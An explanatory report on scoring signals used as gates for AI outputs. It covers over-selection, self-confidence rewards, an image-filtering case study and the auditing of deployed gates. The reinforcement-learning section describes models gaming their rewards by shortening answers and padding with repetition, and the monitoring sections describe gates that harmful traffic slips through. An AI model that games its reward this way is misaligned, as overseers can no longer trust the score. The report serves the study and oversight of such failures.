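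Other remedies are also partial. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes more pessimistic scoring and notes that combining several reward models reduces over-selection but doesn't eliminate it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates the problem, but says this variant may be too conservative in practice.

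### When a few errors are very large

How much strong selection achieves also depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, again treat the signal as quality plus independent error, and ask what happens to the average quality above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is *light-tailed*, so that large values are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, average quality keeps rising for as long as better outputs exist. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then

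$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[Q\mid Q+Z\ge t]=E[Q].$$

In other words, extreme selection gives outputs no better than a random choice would.

Suppose the threshold is 10. If quality and noise are both standard normal, outputs above the threshold are very rare, but their average quality is about 5. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. About one output in 100 then has an error above 10, while only about one in 10²³ has a quality above 10. Nearly every output above the threshold is there because of its error, so the average quality is only about 0.2. At a threshold of 20, it is about 0.1. Above a certain point, then, outputs with a higher signal have lower average quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same pattern, a negative correlation among the top scores when errors follow a power law with a thicker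 tail than the target's.

When developers train a model to score well, they often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can still get a very high average score without producing better outputs. It could do this by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score, which would hardly change its overall behaviour.

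The reward models they examined seemed to be light-tailed, so this worst case may be uncommon at present. But their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the error to be independent of quality, which they say seems not to hold in practice. In the worked model, no degenerate output scores above 6, yet selection fails because the worst outputs have the largest errors. Semantic entropy has a similar weakness with errors that a model repeats every time.

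### Training a model on its own confidence

Selection can only choose among outputs that the model already produces. Reinforcement learning gives each output a reward and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Repeating this thousands of times can make once-rare outputs common.

Several research groups have used a model's own confidence, entropy or majority vote as the reward, because this requires no marked answers. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an entropy reward is useful only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions in use.

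He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards on a small Qwen model learning mathematics. Early in training, rewarding agreement with the majority answer worked as well as rewarding correct answers, and sometimes better. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned the settings for all five rewards, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the training questions.

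Their explanation is that these rewards make the model more certain of whatever it already tends to answer. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of that answer. After one round, the odds go from 60:40 to 120:40, so the model gives that answer 75% of the time. The next three rounds raise this to 86%, 92% and 96%. The same happens whether the answer is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three, and the model just became more certain on the other 22.

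The models also found ways to raise each reward without solving the problems:

- When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, answers became too short, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- When the reward was low average entropy, the model repeated itself. If 100 tokens of real reasoning have an entropy of 1 each, adding 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 cuts the average to 0.11.
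- When the reward was a majority vote or *self-certainty*, a measure closely related to DeepConf's token confidence, performance declined more slowly.

Other studies found similar failures. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), self-certainty rose while accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero for two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority-vote and self-certainty rewards were brittle, and that only models specialised in mathematics partly avoided the decline.

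Training on a signal can also make it useless as a gate. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that training on self-certainty raised certainty for both right and wrong programs, so the signal separated them less well. Suppose the hospital trained its model on majority votes until its ten answers to each question were identical, without changing the most common answer to any question. Semantic entropy would be 0 for all 1,000 marked questions. The gate would show every answer, and the error rate among answers shown would rise from 6.5% to 20%, the same as with no gate.

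He et al. found that training with these rewards on small datasets avoided collapse, and could improve results on other problems even when the model's preferred answers to the training problems were wrong. For longer training, they prefer rewards based on checks outside the model, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. A proof checker accepts the same proofs however confident the model becomes, but a model may still learn to write programs that pass an incomplete set of tests without working properly.

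### When random rewards help

An increase in accuracy after training on a signal doesn't show that the signal tracks correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models on rewards unrelated to the answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the AIME 2025 contest.

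Researchers disagree about the cause, and the review describes three explanations. One is that training reinforced the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Reinforcement learning usually limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, and this limit can favour tokens that are already likely, even if the rewards are random.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that random rewards push the model towards retrieving memorised answers.

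On the third explanation, the outcome depends on how strong the model is to begin with, because the update limit has too small an effect to teach anything and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) lends some support to the idea that the starting point matters, since two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical outputs and random rewards changed by different amounts. The prompt also mattered, as training on random tokens had very different results with and without mathematics instructions.

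Part of the gain may also be a measurement artefact. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that Qwen's mathematics models are so sensitive to prompt format that leaving out a standard instruction can substantially change their starting score.

Developers can allow for all of these explanations by training a second copy of the model with random rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, so if training on confidence raised it by 24, the confidence signal could account for only 2.6 points of the gain. Developers should also test on problems published after the model's training data were collected, and on a model from another family.

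### Testing at the strength to be used

Operators should test a signal on outputs selected the same way the system will select them. If the system will show the highest-scoring of 100 answers, they should generate 100 answers to each test question and grade the one the signal scores highest. In the worked model, 100 randomly chosen outputs would include about one degenerate output, while 100 outputs selected this way would include about 63. Both tests require people to grade 100 outputs, but the second requires the system to generate 10,000.

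Operators can find roughly where more selection starts to do harm by grading the outputs the signal picks at several selection strengths, such as the best of 1, 10 and 100 candidates. They should do this separately for each main type of question, and again if they later move from 10 candidates to 100 or to a stricter threshold.

Operators also need a new test if the signal influences training, even indirectly, as when developers train the next version only on outputs that passed the gate or keep whichever version has the highest average confidence. The old threshold and error rates no longer apply, so operators have to mark fresh outputs from the new model. They should repeat this at intervals during a long training run, because in He and colleagues' experiments, models that later collapsed would have passed a single early test.

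## A worked case: filtering generated images by guidance magnitude

Guidance magnitude measures how much a prompt changes an image model's predictions. It makes a good test case because researchers have interpreted much the same number in opposite ways. Some discard images with low values as likely to be poor. Others treat high values as a warning that the model is copying a training image or that the picture will be distorted.

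### How the filter works

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of, say, 50 steps. At every step, a neural network predicts what to remove. With *classifier-free guidance*, the network makes this prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the system exaggerates the difference. If $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_\emptyset$ the prediction without it and $w$ the guidance scale, the system uses

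$$\epsilon_\emptyset+w(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\emptyset).$$

Suppose the prediction for one value in the image is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At a guidance scale of 5, the system uses 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. A higher scale usually makes images follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

Wang, Tang and Chang (2025), in *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More*, propose judging an image by the total size of these differences. Their *accumulated score difference* is

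$$\mathcal{E}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|S(x_t,c)-S(x_t,\emptyset)\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the unfinished image at step $t$ and $S$ is the network's prediction with the prompt $c$ or without one. ("Score" is the technical name for such a prediction and doesn't mean a mark for quality.) For an image of two values and three steps, the differences might be (0.3, 0.4), (0.1, 0.2) and (0, 0.1). Their squared lengths are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01, so the sum is 0.31.

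Guidance already requires both predictions, so the sum costs almost nothing to compute. The filter, CFG-Rejection, uses it as follows:

1. Start several images for the same prompt, for instance 20, each from different noise.
2. After a fixed number of steps, add up each image's differences so far.
3. Discard the images with the lowest sums and finish the rest.

Finishing all 20 images takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 steps. Continuing only four of them after step 20 takes 20 × 20 + 4 × 30 = 520 steps.

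### The evidence that it works

Wang and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy problem in which each "image" is a point on a plane. The points form a tree with a dense trunk and sparse branches, and a formula gives the exact density at any position. Points with high sums mostly ended up in the trunk, while those that landed far from their class often had sums near zero. The pattern was similar at every guidance scale tested. But high density doesn't guarantee quality, since some plain, unfamiliar images also scored too high on likelihood.

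They then generated 10,000 images in 50 classes from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Keeping the top 10% raised the average score on HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer, from 26.13 to 26.57. The average score from a similar model of aesthetic quality rose from 4.82 to 4.86. When they chose which images to keep after only 10 of the 32 steps, the HPSv2 average reached 26.31 and the aesthetic score didn't improve.

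The most informative test is GenEval, which has 553 prompts in six categories, such as showing two named objects or a given number of objects. The table shows the share of images that passed when Wang and colleagues kept four at random and when they kept the four with the highest full sums. The overall figure is the average of the six categories.

| Model and guidance scale | Category | Random four | Top 4 of 20 | Top 4 of 50 |
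|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, scale 5 | Overall | 0.415 | 0.451 | 0.454 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, scale 5 | Two objects | 0.354 | 0.491 | 0.518 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, scale 5 | Counting | 0.336 | 0.324 | 0.341 |
| SDXL, scale 5 | Overall | 0.539 | 0.547 | 0.540 |
| SDXL, scale 5 | Two objects | 0.699 | 0.764 | 0.768 |
| SDXL, scale 5 | Counting | 0.409 | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| SDXL, scale 9 | Overall | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.551 |
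| SDXL, scale 9 | Counting | 0.435 | 0.367 | 0.328 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 improves a lot on two-object prompts. Its small fall in counting could be chance, because a fall of 0.012 is about four images out of 320 (GenEval has 80 counting prompts, with four images each). On SDXL, a larger and newer model, counting falls further as the selection gets stricter, by the equivalent of 27 images at scale 5. That looks like over-selection in one category, which is easy to miss because the overall average barely changes.

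Wang and colleagues suggest that SDXL's images already lie mostly in dense regions, which leaves little for the filter to improve. This could explain why the gains are small, but not why counting gets worse. Another possibility is that the signal partly tracks how prominent an object is. In their sample pictures, airships with low sums are faint or tiny, and those with high sums are large and clear. Such a signal would help when a model tends to leave out one of two objects, but it might not help with a request for exactly three small ones. Operators could check this by testing whether adding the sum to a trivial predictor, the object's area, improves the prediction.

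GenEval is also a proxy. According to *LoopPrune* (2026), a study of how to shrink image models, GenEval scores images using an object detector and CLIP, a model that compares images with text. If the detector recognises large, central objects more easily than others, GenEval could exaggerate the benefit of a filter that favours them.

### What theory explains so far

Wang and colleagues say their main limitation is the lack of theory. They ask what conditions guarantee the correlation and when filtering early preserves an image's meaning. Other researchers have partly answered these questions, but not enough to predict where the filter will fail.

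For a perfectly trained network, Bayes' rule shows what the difference is:

$$S(x_t,c)-S(x_t,\emptyset)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t).$$

Here $p(c\mid x_t)$ is the probability that the unfinished image belongs with the prompt. The difference measures how steeply the logarithm of this probability changes as the image changes, not how high the probability is. Suppose an image is a single number $x$ and $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x=-2$, the probability is 0.12 and the slope of $\log p$ is 0.88. At $x=2$, the probability is 0.88 and the slope is 0.12. An image that matches the prompt worse can therefore have the larger difference at any one moment, so the filter's success must depend on something more than this formula.

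Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, proved a result that includes an accumulated squared difference. They showed that guidance lowers the average of $1/p$ for the finished images, and that the reduction equals

$$\int \frac{w}{t}\,E\left[\frac{1}{p_t}\,\|S(x_t,c)-S(x_t,\emptyset)\|^2\right]dt.$$

In this formula, $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to almost 1 for a finished image, $p_t$ is the probability of a match at time $t$, and $w$ is the strength of the added guidance. A large accumulated difference therefore corresponds to a large average improvement from guidance. But the images that improve most aren't necessarily the best matches. Raising one image's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers $1/p$ by 8, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.14, although the second image is the better match.

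The result also holds only on average. In Jiao and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, some images were less likely to match their class with guidance than without it, at every guidance scale they tried.

*Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) questions whether the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt mainly reflects the prompt's effect. The model learns the promptless prediction from only a fraction of the training examples, so that prediction is less accurate. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the two predictions are nearly the same where guidance helps most, and the difference in their accuracy seems to matter more than the effect of the prompt. A high sum could therefore partly reflect a poor promptless prediction.

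In language models that generate text by a similar process, the direction of guidance seems to matter as well as its size. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) shows that a small amount of guidance helps at a given step only if it shifts probability towards continuations that are more likely to succeed. If it shifts probability the other way, a larger difference does more harm. Each of the paper's 13 tasks included some prompts that guidance helped and some that it harmed. Wang and colleagues propose adding a measure of direction to their image filter.

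An engineer who knew all of this still couldn't have predicted that filtering would help with two objects but hurt counting. Someone deciding whether to use the filter as a gate has its past results and only a partial explanation of them.

### The same difference as a sign of copying

Image models sometimes reproduce training images almost exactly, which can expose the models' owners to copyright and privacy claims. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) detect prompts that cause this by averaging the size of the same difference over the steps, without squaring it. They reason that the starting noise normally has a large influence on the result, but a memorised prompt overrides it and leads to the same picture every time.

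They compared 500 memorised prompts for an early version of Stable Diffusion with 2,000 others that they assumed were not memorised. Using only the first step of generating a single image, the detector had an AUROC of 0.960. Using the first ten steps, it had an AUROC of 0.989 and caught 94% of memorised prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

This signal has a much better explanation than the filter does. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, start from the fact that pure noise contains no information about the final image. Without a prompt, the network's best first guess is therefore roughly the average of all its training images, $\mu$. With a memorised prompt, the guess is already close to one training image, $x^*$. Guidance at scale $g$ exaggerates the gap and produces approximately

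$$\mu+g(x^*-\mu).$$

If one value averages 0.5 over the training images and is 0.8 in the copied image, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.75. This pushes the unfinished image strongly towards the copied image. The promptless prediction then moves the same way, so the gap between it and the prompted prediction eventually shrinks. A small gap late in the process therefore doesn't rule out copying. The account assumes idealised predictions, and Kim and colleagues haven't extended it to flow models, a related family that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5.

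Size alone doesn't cause the copying, however. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a method that changes both the size and the direction of guidance. The full method reduced a measure of similarity to training images by 0.201, changing only the direction reduced it by 0.203, and changing only the size reduced it by 0.048. An operator who shrank the guidance until the detector stopped raising alarms might therefore leave much of the copying in place.

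The detector compares prompts, whereas the CFG-Rejection filter compares images for one prompt, so keeping images with high values doesn't necessarily select copies. If every image for a prompt is a copy, the filter doesn't change the share of copies. If five of 20 images are copies, four images chosen at random would include one copy on average. But if the copies also had the highest sums, all four images that the filter kept would be copies.

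The published AUROC can't show which of these happens, just as an AUROC pooled across questions can't show how well a signal ranks answers to the same question. Kim and colleagues generated 20 images for each of 446 prompts, which is the right kind of data for comparing images from the same prompt, but they averaged the differences within each prompt. They counted a prompt as memorised if at least one of its 20 images closely matched the paired training image, and only 135 prompts did. To measure the filter's effect, operators need prompts that produce both copies and original images. They can then compare the share of copies among the four images with the highest sums with the share among all 20.

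### When a high value goes with worse images

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MAMBO-G*, found a pattern that seems to contradict the filter directly. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 20 different noise patterns per prompt and measured a ratio at the first step:

$$r=\frac{\|v_c-v_\emptyset\|}{\|v_\emptyset\|},$$

where $v_c$ and $v_\emptyset$ are the model's predictions with and without the prompt. The half of the images with higher ratios got clearly lower marks from ImageReward, another model that predicts human preferences.

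Their explanation is that strong guidance at the start pushes every image for a prompt in the same general direction, regardless of its particular noise, and can push it too far. They therefore reduce the guidance scale when the ratio is high, using

$$w(r)=1+(w_{\max}-1)e^{-\alpha r}.$$

With the default settings of $w_{\max}=10$ and $\alpha=8$, a ratio of 0.05 gives a scale of 7.0, and a ratio of 0.3 gives 1.8. Setting the scale this way on Qwen-Image, another image model, raised the average ImageReward score from 0.12 to 1.08 with ten steps. Applying the average reduction to every image raised the score to 0.83, so most of the gain came from weaker guidance early on, and the rest from adjusting it to each image.

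The conflict with CFG-Rejection may be smaller than it looks. Zhu and colleagues derive that $v_c-v_\emptyset$ is the same at the first step for every image with the same prompt, because pure noise contains no information about the picture. The ratio then varies only because $\|v_\emptyset\|$ does, so a high ratio reflects a small promptless prediction, not a large difference. For the same reason, the first step can't help CFG-Rejection rank images for one prompt. The two studies also used different models and numbers of steps. To find out which pattern holds on a new model, an operator has to compute both numbers for the same images. Anyone who adopts MAMBO-G also needs to retest the filter, because changing the guidance changes the differences that the filter adds up.

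How long the filter should wait also depends on the guidance scale. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) found that guidance delays the point at which an image's composition settles, and that higher scales delay it more. That study tested flow models, but Wang and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit this pattern. When the filter cut images after ten of 50 steps, it achieved 82% of the full sum's overall gain at scale 5 but only 44% at scale 9.

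The early cut also selected for different qualities than the full sum did. At scale 5, it raised the pass rate for two objects from 0.354 to only 0.380, while the full sum raised it to 0.491, but it raised the pass rate for counting from 0.336 to 0.411. A test of the full sum is therefore weak evidence about a filter that acts early.

### Saving compute on drafts

The filter is suitable for choosing drafts on a model where operators have measured a benefit. If it keeps a poor draft, the user can ask for another. Choosing drafts counts as choosing among candidates, so the filter has to beat a simpler method on each main type of prompt. On the published figures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 qualifies for two-object prompts, while SDXL at scale 9 gains nothing overall and does worse on counting prompts.

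The comparison should use equal computing time. The 520 steps needed to cut 20 images to four would produce ten finished images without a filter, and a user might prefer to choose from those. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet test, when computing time was short, filtering after five steps beat finishing fewer images and selecting the best with a preference model. Some newer models, such as FLUX.1-dev, have guidance built in and don't normally compute the two predictions separately, so getting the signal requires an extra run of the network.

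Operators should also try a trained alternative. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) predicts the quality of the finished image from early steps. Its predictions are almost useless at the first step and best at around the tenth. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses similar early predictions to stop generating unpromising images, and reports large savings with little loss of quality. These methods need training data, but a company that collects its users' choices may have plenty.

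### Choosing images for publication

Operators shouldn't publish images chosen by the filter without further checks. A copied photograph in an advertisement can lead to a lawsuit, and nobody has established whether copies are more or less common among the images the filter keeps. Until operators have measured this by comparing images generated from the same prompt, they should use the sum at most to decide which images an editor sees first, and should search for close matches to every image they intend to publish.

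Wen and colleagues' detector can help with that search by identifying risky prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is memorised and the published error rates hold. Out of 100,000 prompts, the detector would flag 94 of the 100 memorised ones and 999 others, so only about 9% of flags would be right. That is accurate enough to justify searching a flagged prompt's images more thoroughly, but not to justify blocking every flagged prompt. The detector would also miss six memorised prompts, so a low guidance magnitude shouldn't exempt an image from the search. The real false positive rate may differ from the published one, since a quarter of the prompts assumed to be clean were random strings of characters, which few customers would type.

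An operator could reasonably use high values both to flag prompts whose images all have unusually large differences and to prefer images with higher sums for the remaining prompts. Each rule needs its own test and threshold.

### Certifying that an image matches its prompt

Passing the filter doesn't guarantee that an image matches its prompt, because the filter keeps the top four images even if all 20 are wrong. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 at guidance scale 5, an average of 55% of the selected images failed across GenEval's six categories. For prompts that specify the positions of objects, 95% failed.

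A fixed threshold wouldn't solve this, because the sum depends on the model, the prompt and the guidance scale. Wang and colleagues had to rescale the differences at each step for SDXL but not for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the two models used different sampling methods. More fundamentally, the difference measures how much the prompt changes a prediction, and a prompt can change the predictions a great deal and still produce the wrong picture, such as one with five cats instead of the four requested.

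*Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) develops a calibrated score for images of combinations that a model never saw in training, and finds that some aspects of quality cannot be judged without real examples of the combination. To certify an image, operators need to check the finished picture against the request, for instance with a human reviewer or a program that counts the cats, and measure how often that check is wrong.

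## Running the gate: audits, monitoring and withdrawal

Once a gate is live, its operators stop getting the kind of evidence that justified using it. People marked every answer as right or wrong during testing, but in use nobody sees the outputs the gate blocks, and few people check the ones it passes. The operators have a log of the gate's decisions that doesn't show which ones were mistakes.

### Errors that leave no record

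Courts have a similar problem with bail. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether they would have returned for trial, so the records cover only released defendants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the problem of selective labels and says it is pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, lending, hiring and content moderation.

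Complaints fill only part of the gap, because users report only the errors they notice. A doctor may report an answer that names a nonexistent drug but act on one that gives a plausible wrong dose. Counting blocks doesn't help. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that harmful content that slips past a safety classifier counts as passed traffic, so the number of blocks stays the same.

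### Marking a random sample from both sides

The remedy is to check separate random samples of the outputs the gate passed and those it blocked. Suppose the hospital's gate handles 10,000 answers in a month, passing 7,700 and blocking 2,300. Pharmacists check 200 from each group and find 13 wrong answers among those passed and 130 among those blocked.

Each marked answer from the first group represents 38.5 answers, and each from the second represents 11.5. The gate therefore showed about 500 wrong answers and withheld about 1,495, which gives a false negative rate of 25%. Ignoring the weights would give 13/143, or 9%. The pharmacists shouldn't see the gate's decision before they mark an answer, because it could influence their judgement.

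Pharmacists can grade a withheld answer without showing it to a doctor. A blocked payment is harder to judge because the customer can't confirm or dispute it. Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, recommends adding randomness to live decisions. For example, a company could let through a random 5% of the payments it would normally block and count each one as 20. The company would have to accept the fraud among those payments to learn how often the gate is wrong.

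Releasing a random sample of blocked requests is a bad idea when the requests are dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* warns that attackers can exploit randomness in a gate by repeating a request until it succeeds. If a gate let through 1% of blocked requests at random, someone who sent the same request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting it through. Operators should have people read a sample of the blocked requests instead of releasing any.

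### How many outputs to mark

Suppose 1% of the outputs a gate passes are bad, and the operators want to know if this rises to 2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With $p_0$ as the old error rate and $p_1$ as the new one, they need to mark about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

passed outputs. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here the top of the fraction is 0.164 + 0.118 = 0.282 and the bottom is 0.01, so $n$ is about 800. At 100 outputs a day, that takes eight days.

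| Rise in the error rate | Outputs to mark | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 236 | 3 |
| 1% to 2% | 792 | 8 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 2,830 | 29 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,030 | 81 |

The formula is approximate because errors come in whole numbers. If the operators mark 800 outputs and raise the alarm at 13 errors, the exact chance of a false alarm is 6% and the chance of detecting the rise is 81%.

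Eight days may be too long. If the service releases 10,000 outputs a day, a rise from 1% to 2% adds 800 bad ones before the operators have their result. They can mark more outputs each day, or restrict the gate to uses where 800 extra errors would do little harm.

An automatic judge, such as a second language model, can make each human mark more informative. Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 passed outputs as wrong. People then mark a random 500 of the 10,000 and find 2.2% wrong, while the judge flagged 3.2% of the same 500. The judge overestimates by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 2%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that does this for weekly batches, each with a few human marks and many automatic ones.

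Concentrating human labels on the outputs that the judge is unsure about can increase the number of labels needed. If an output the judge is confident about has a one in 1,000 chance of selection, a single error found there has to count as 1,000 errors, and the test must allow for that possibility even if no such error turns up. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, studied a similar choice when deciding whether an update made a model better or worse. A standard rule that mostly selects uncertain cases needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own method needed fewer, partly because it keeps each case's chance of selection above a minimum that depends on how wrong the judge could be.

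### Why watching the scores is not enough

Marking takes people's time, but every output already has a score, so many operators watch the distribution of scores and investigate if it changes. This catches some problems, such as an influx of unfamiliar questions that raises the average entropy. But a gate depends on how the score relates to the target, and that can change while the distribution stays the same.

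Suppose 80% of a medical model's answers have low entropy, and 1% of those are wrong. A new guideline then halves the recommended dose of a common drug. The model keeps giving the old dose with the same confidence, and 4% of its low-entropy answers are now wrong. Because the entropy values haven't changed, monitoring them wouldn't detect the new errors, even with more data or a better statistical test.

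Scores can also miss changes in the mix of cases. Saeed and colleagues changed how often each answer was the right one in a news-sorting task. Monitors based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the text detected the change in at most 1% of trials. A monitor that compared how often the model chose each answer with the usual frequencies detected it in 95% to 99%, after about 36 decisions. The change barely affected the models' accuracy, but the scores would have given no more warning of a harmful change of the same kind.

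The opposite mistake is to treat every change as harmful. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) altered the images given to a network that reads handwritten digits. Some easily visible alterations hardly affected its accuracy. The most damaging one only moved the digit, which looks like the mildest change to a person. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend raising an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Measuring that rise requires marked outputs.

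Monitors that estimate errors without human marks usefully supplement an audit. Sandoval and Topcu trained probes to predict when a safety classifier's verdict was wrong, and tracked the predictions for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately. When they gradually added a new category of mostly harmful material to the traffic, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but typically only once the category made up 11.5% of it. A harmful category that stayed at 1% could easily have gone unnoticed.

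### Checking every day

The calculation of 800 outputs assumes that the operators check the result only once, at the end, but most people would rather check every day. If they run a separate test with a 5% false alarm rate on each day's marks, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in simulations that adding each day's marks to the earlier ones and repeating the test also raises the false alarm rate.

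*Sequential tests* allow people to look as often as they like. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 1%:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. For each marked output, multiply the stake by 2 if the output is wrong and by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, if it is right.
3. Raise the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the error rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, or 5%, however long the test runs.

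The alarm goes off at six errors in the first 100 outputs, 11 in 400 or 16 in 800. A single test at 800 needed only 13 errors, but the alarm's threshold is higher because the operators can stop at any time. Being able to stop early lets them find large problems quickly. The alarm takes about 850 outputs on average if the error rate rises to 2%, but only about 130 if it rises to 5%.

The stake shrinks while the gate works well, which delays a later alarm. After a month at an error rate of 1%, with 100 marks a day, the stake will typically be about 0.0001, and a rise to 2% would then take more than 3,000 further outputs to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to shorten this delay by starting a new test every day, keeping the old ones running, and raising the alarm when any test reaches its limit. With so many tests, a false alarm will happen eventually. A limit of 20 guarantees an average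 of at least 20 days before the first false alarm, and a limit of 365 guarantees an average of at least a year. With the higher limit, detecting a rise to 2% takes up to about 16 days on average.

The old error rate is also an estimate, so operators should allow for its uncertainty. The hospital's observed rate was 6.5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 8.2%. If the hospital tolerates an increase of one percentage point, it should test whether the current rate is above 9.2%. All of these tests still work when marks arrive late, but the alarm is delayed too.

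### Sending the middle to a stronger check

A gate doesn't have to decide every case by itself. In a two-threshold design, also called a cascade, it passes outputs with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends everything in between to a stronger and more expensive check:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{pass} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{stronger check} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{block} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

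Here $s$ is the signal, with high values meaning danger, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the thresholds. Operators can choose the thresholds by first sending every marked case to the stronger check, then using the signal alone to decide more and more cases from the two ends of its range. At each step, they extend the end that adds less error per check avoided.

The Gemini study combined a probe for cyberattack requests with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a weighted average of error rates, the probe alone scored 2.64% and the language model alone 2.04%. Sending the 8% of cases with middling probe scores to the language model gave a lower error than either. (One passage in an appendix puts the share at about 3%, so the exact figure is uncertain.) Sending more cases than the best setting called for raised the error, presumably because the probe was right about some clear cases that the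 language model got wrong. A combination of the two could also beat the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost.

The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the study is much stronger evidence that a cascade saves money than that it makes fewer mistakes. The researchers also chose the best setting using the test data, which tends to inflate the result slightly.

The design's weakness is that it never sends a confident mistake to the stronger check. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests a day, of which 200 are harmful, and its stronger check catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives.

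| Score | Requests | Harmful requests | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, passed | 9,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Middle, sent to the stronger check | 800 | 60 | 6 |
| High, blocked | 200 | 120 | 0 |

The service misses 26 harmful requests a day. Replacing the stronger check with a perfect one would reduce this only to 20, because those 20 never reach it.

Confident mistakes can be far more common on unfamiliar data. Saeed and colleagues gave a small model two sorting tasks unlike its training data. Even the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, which a cascade would have accepted first, were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

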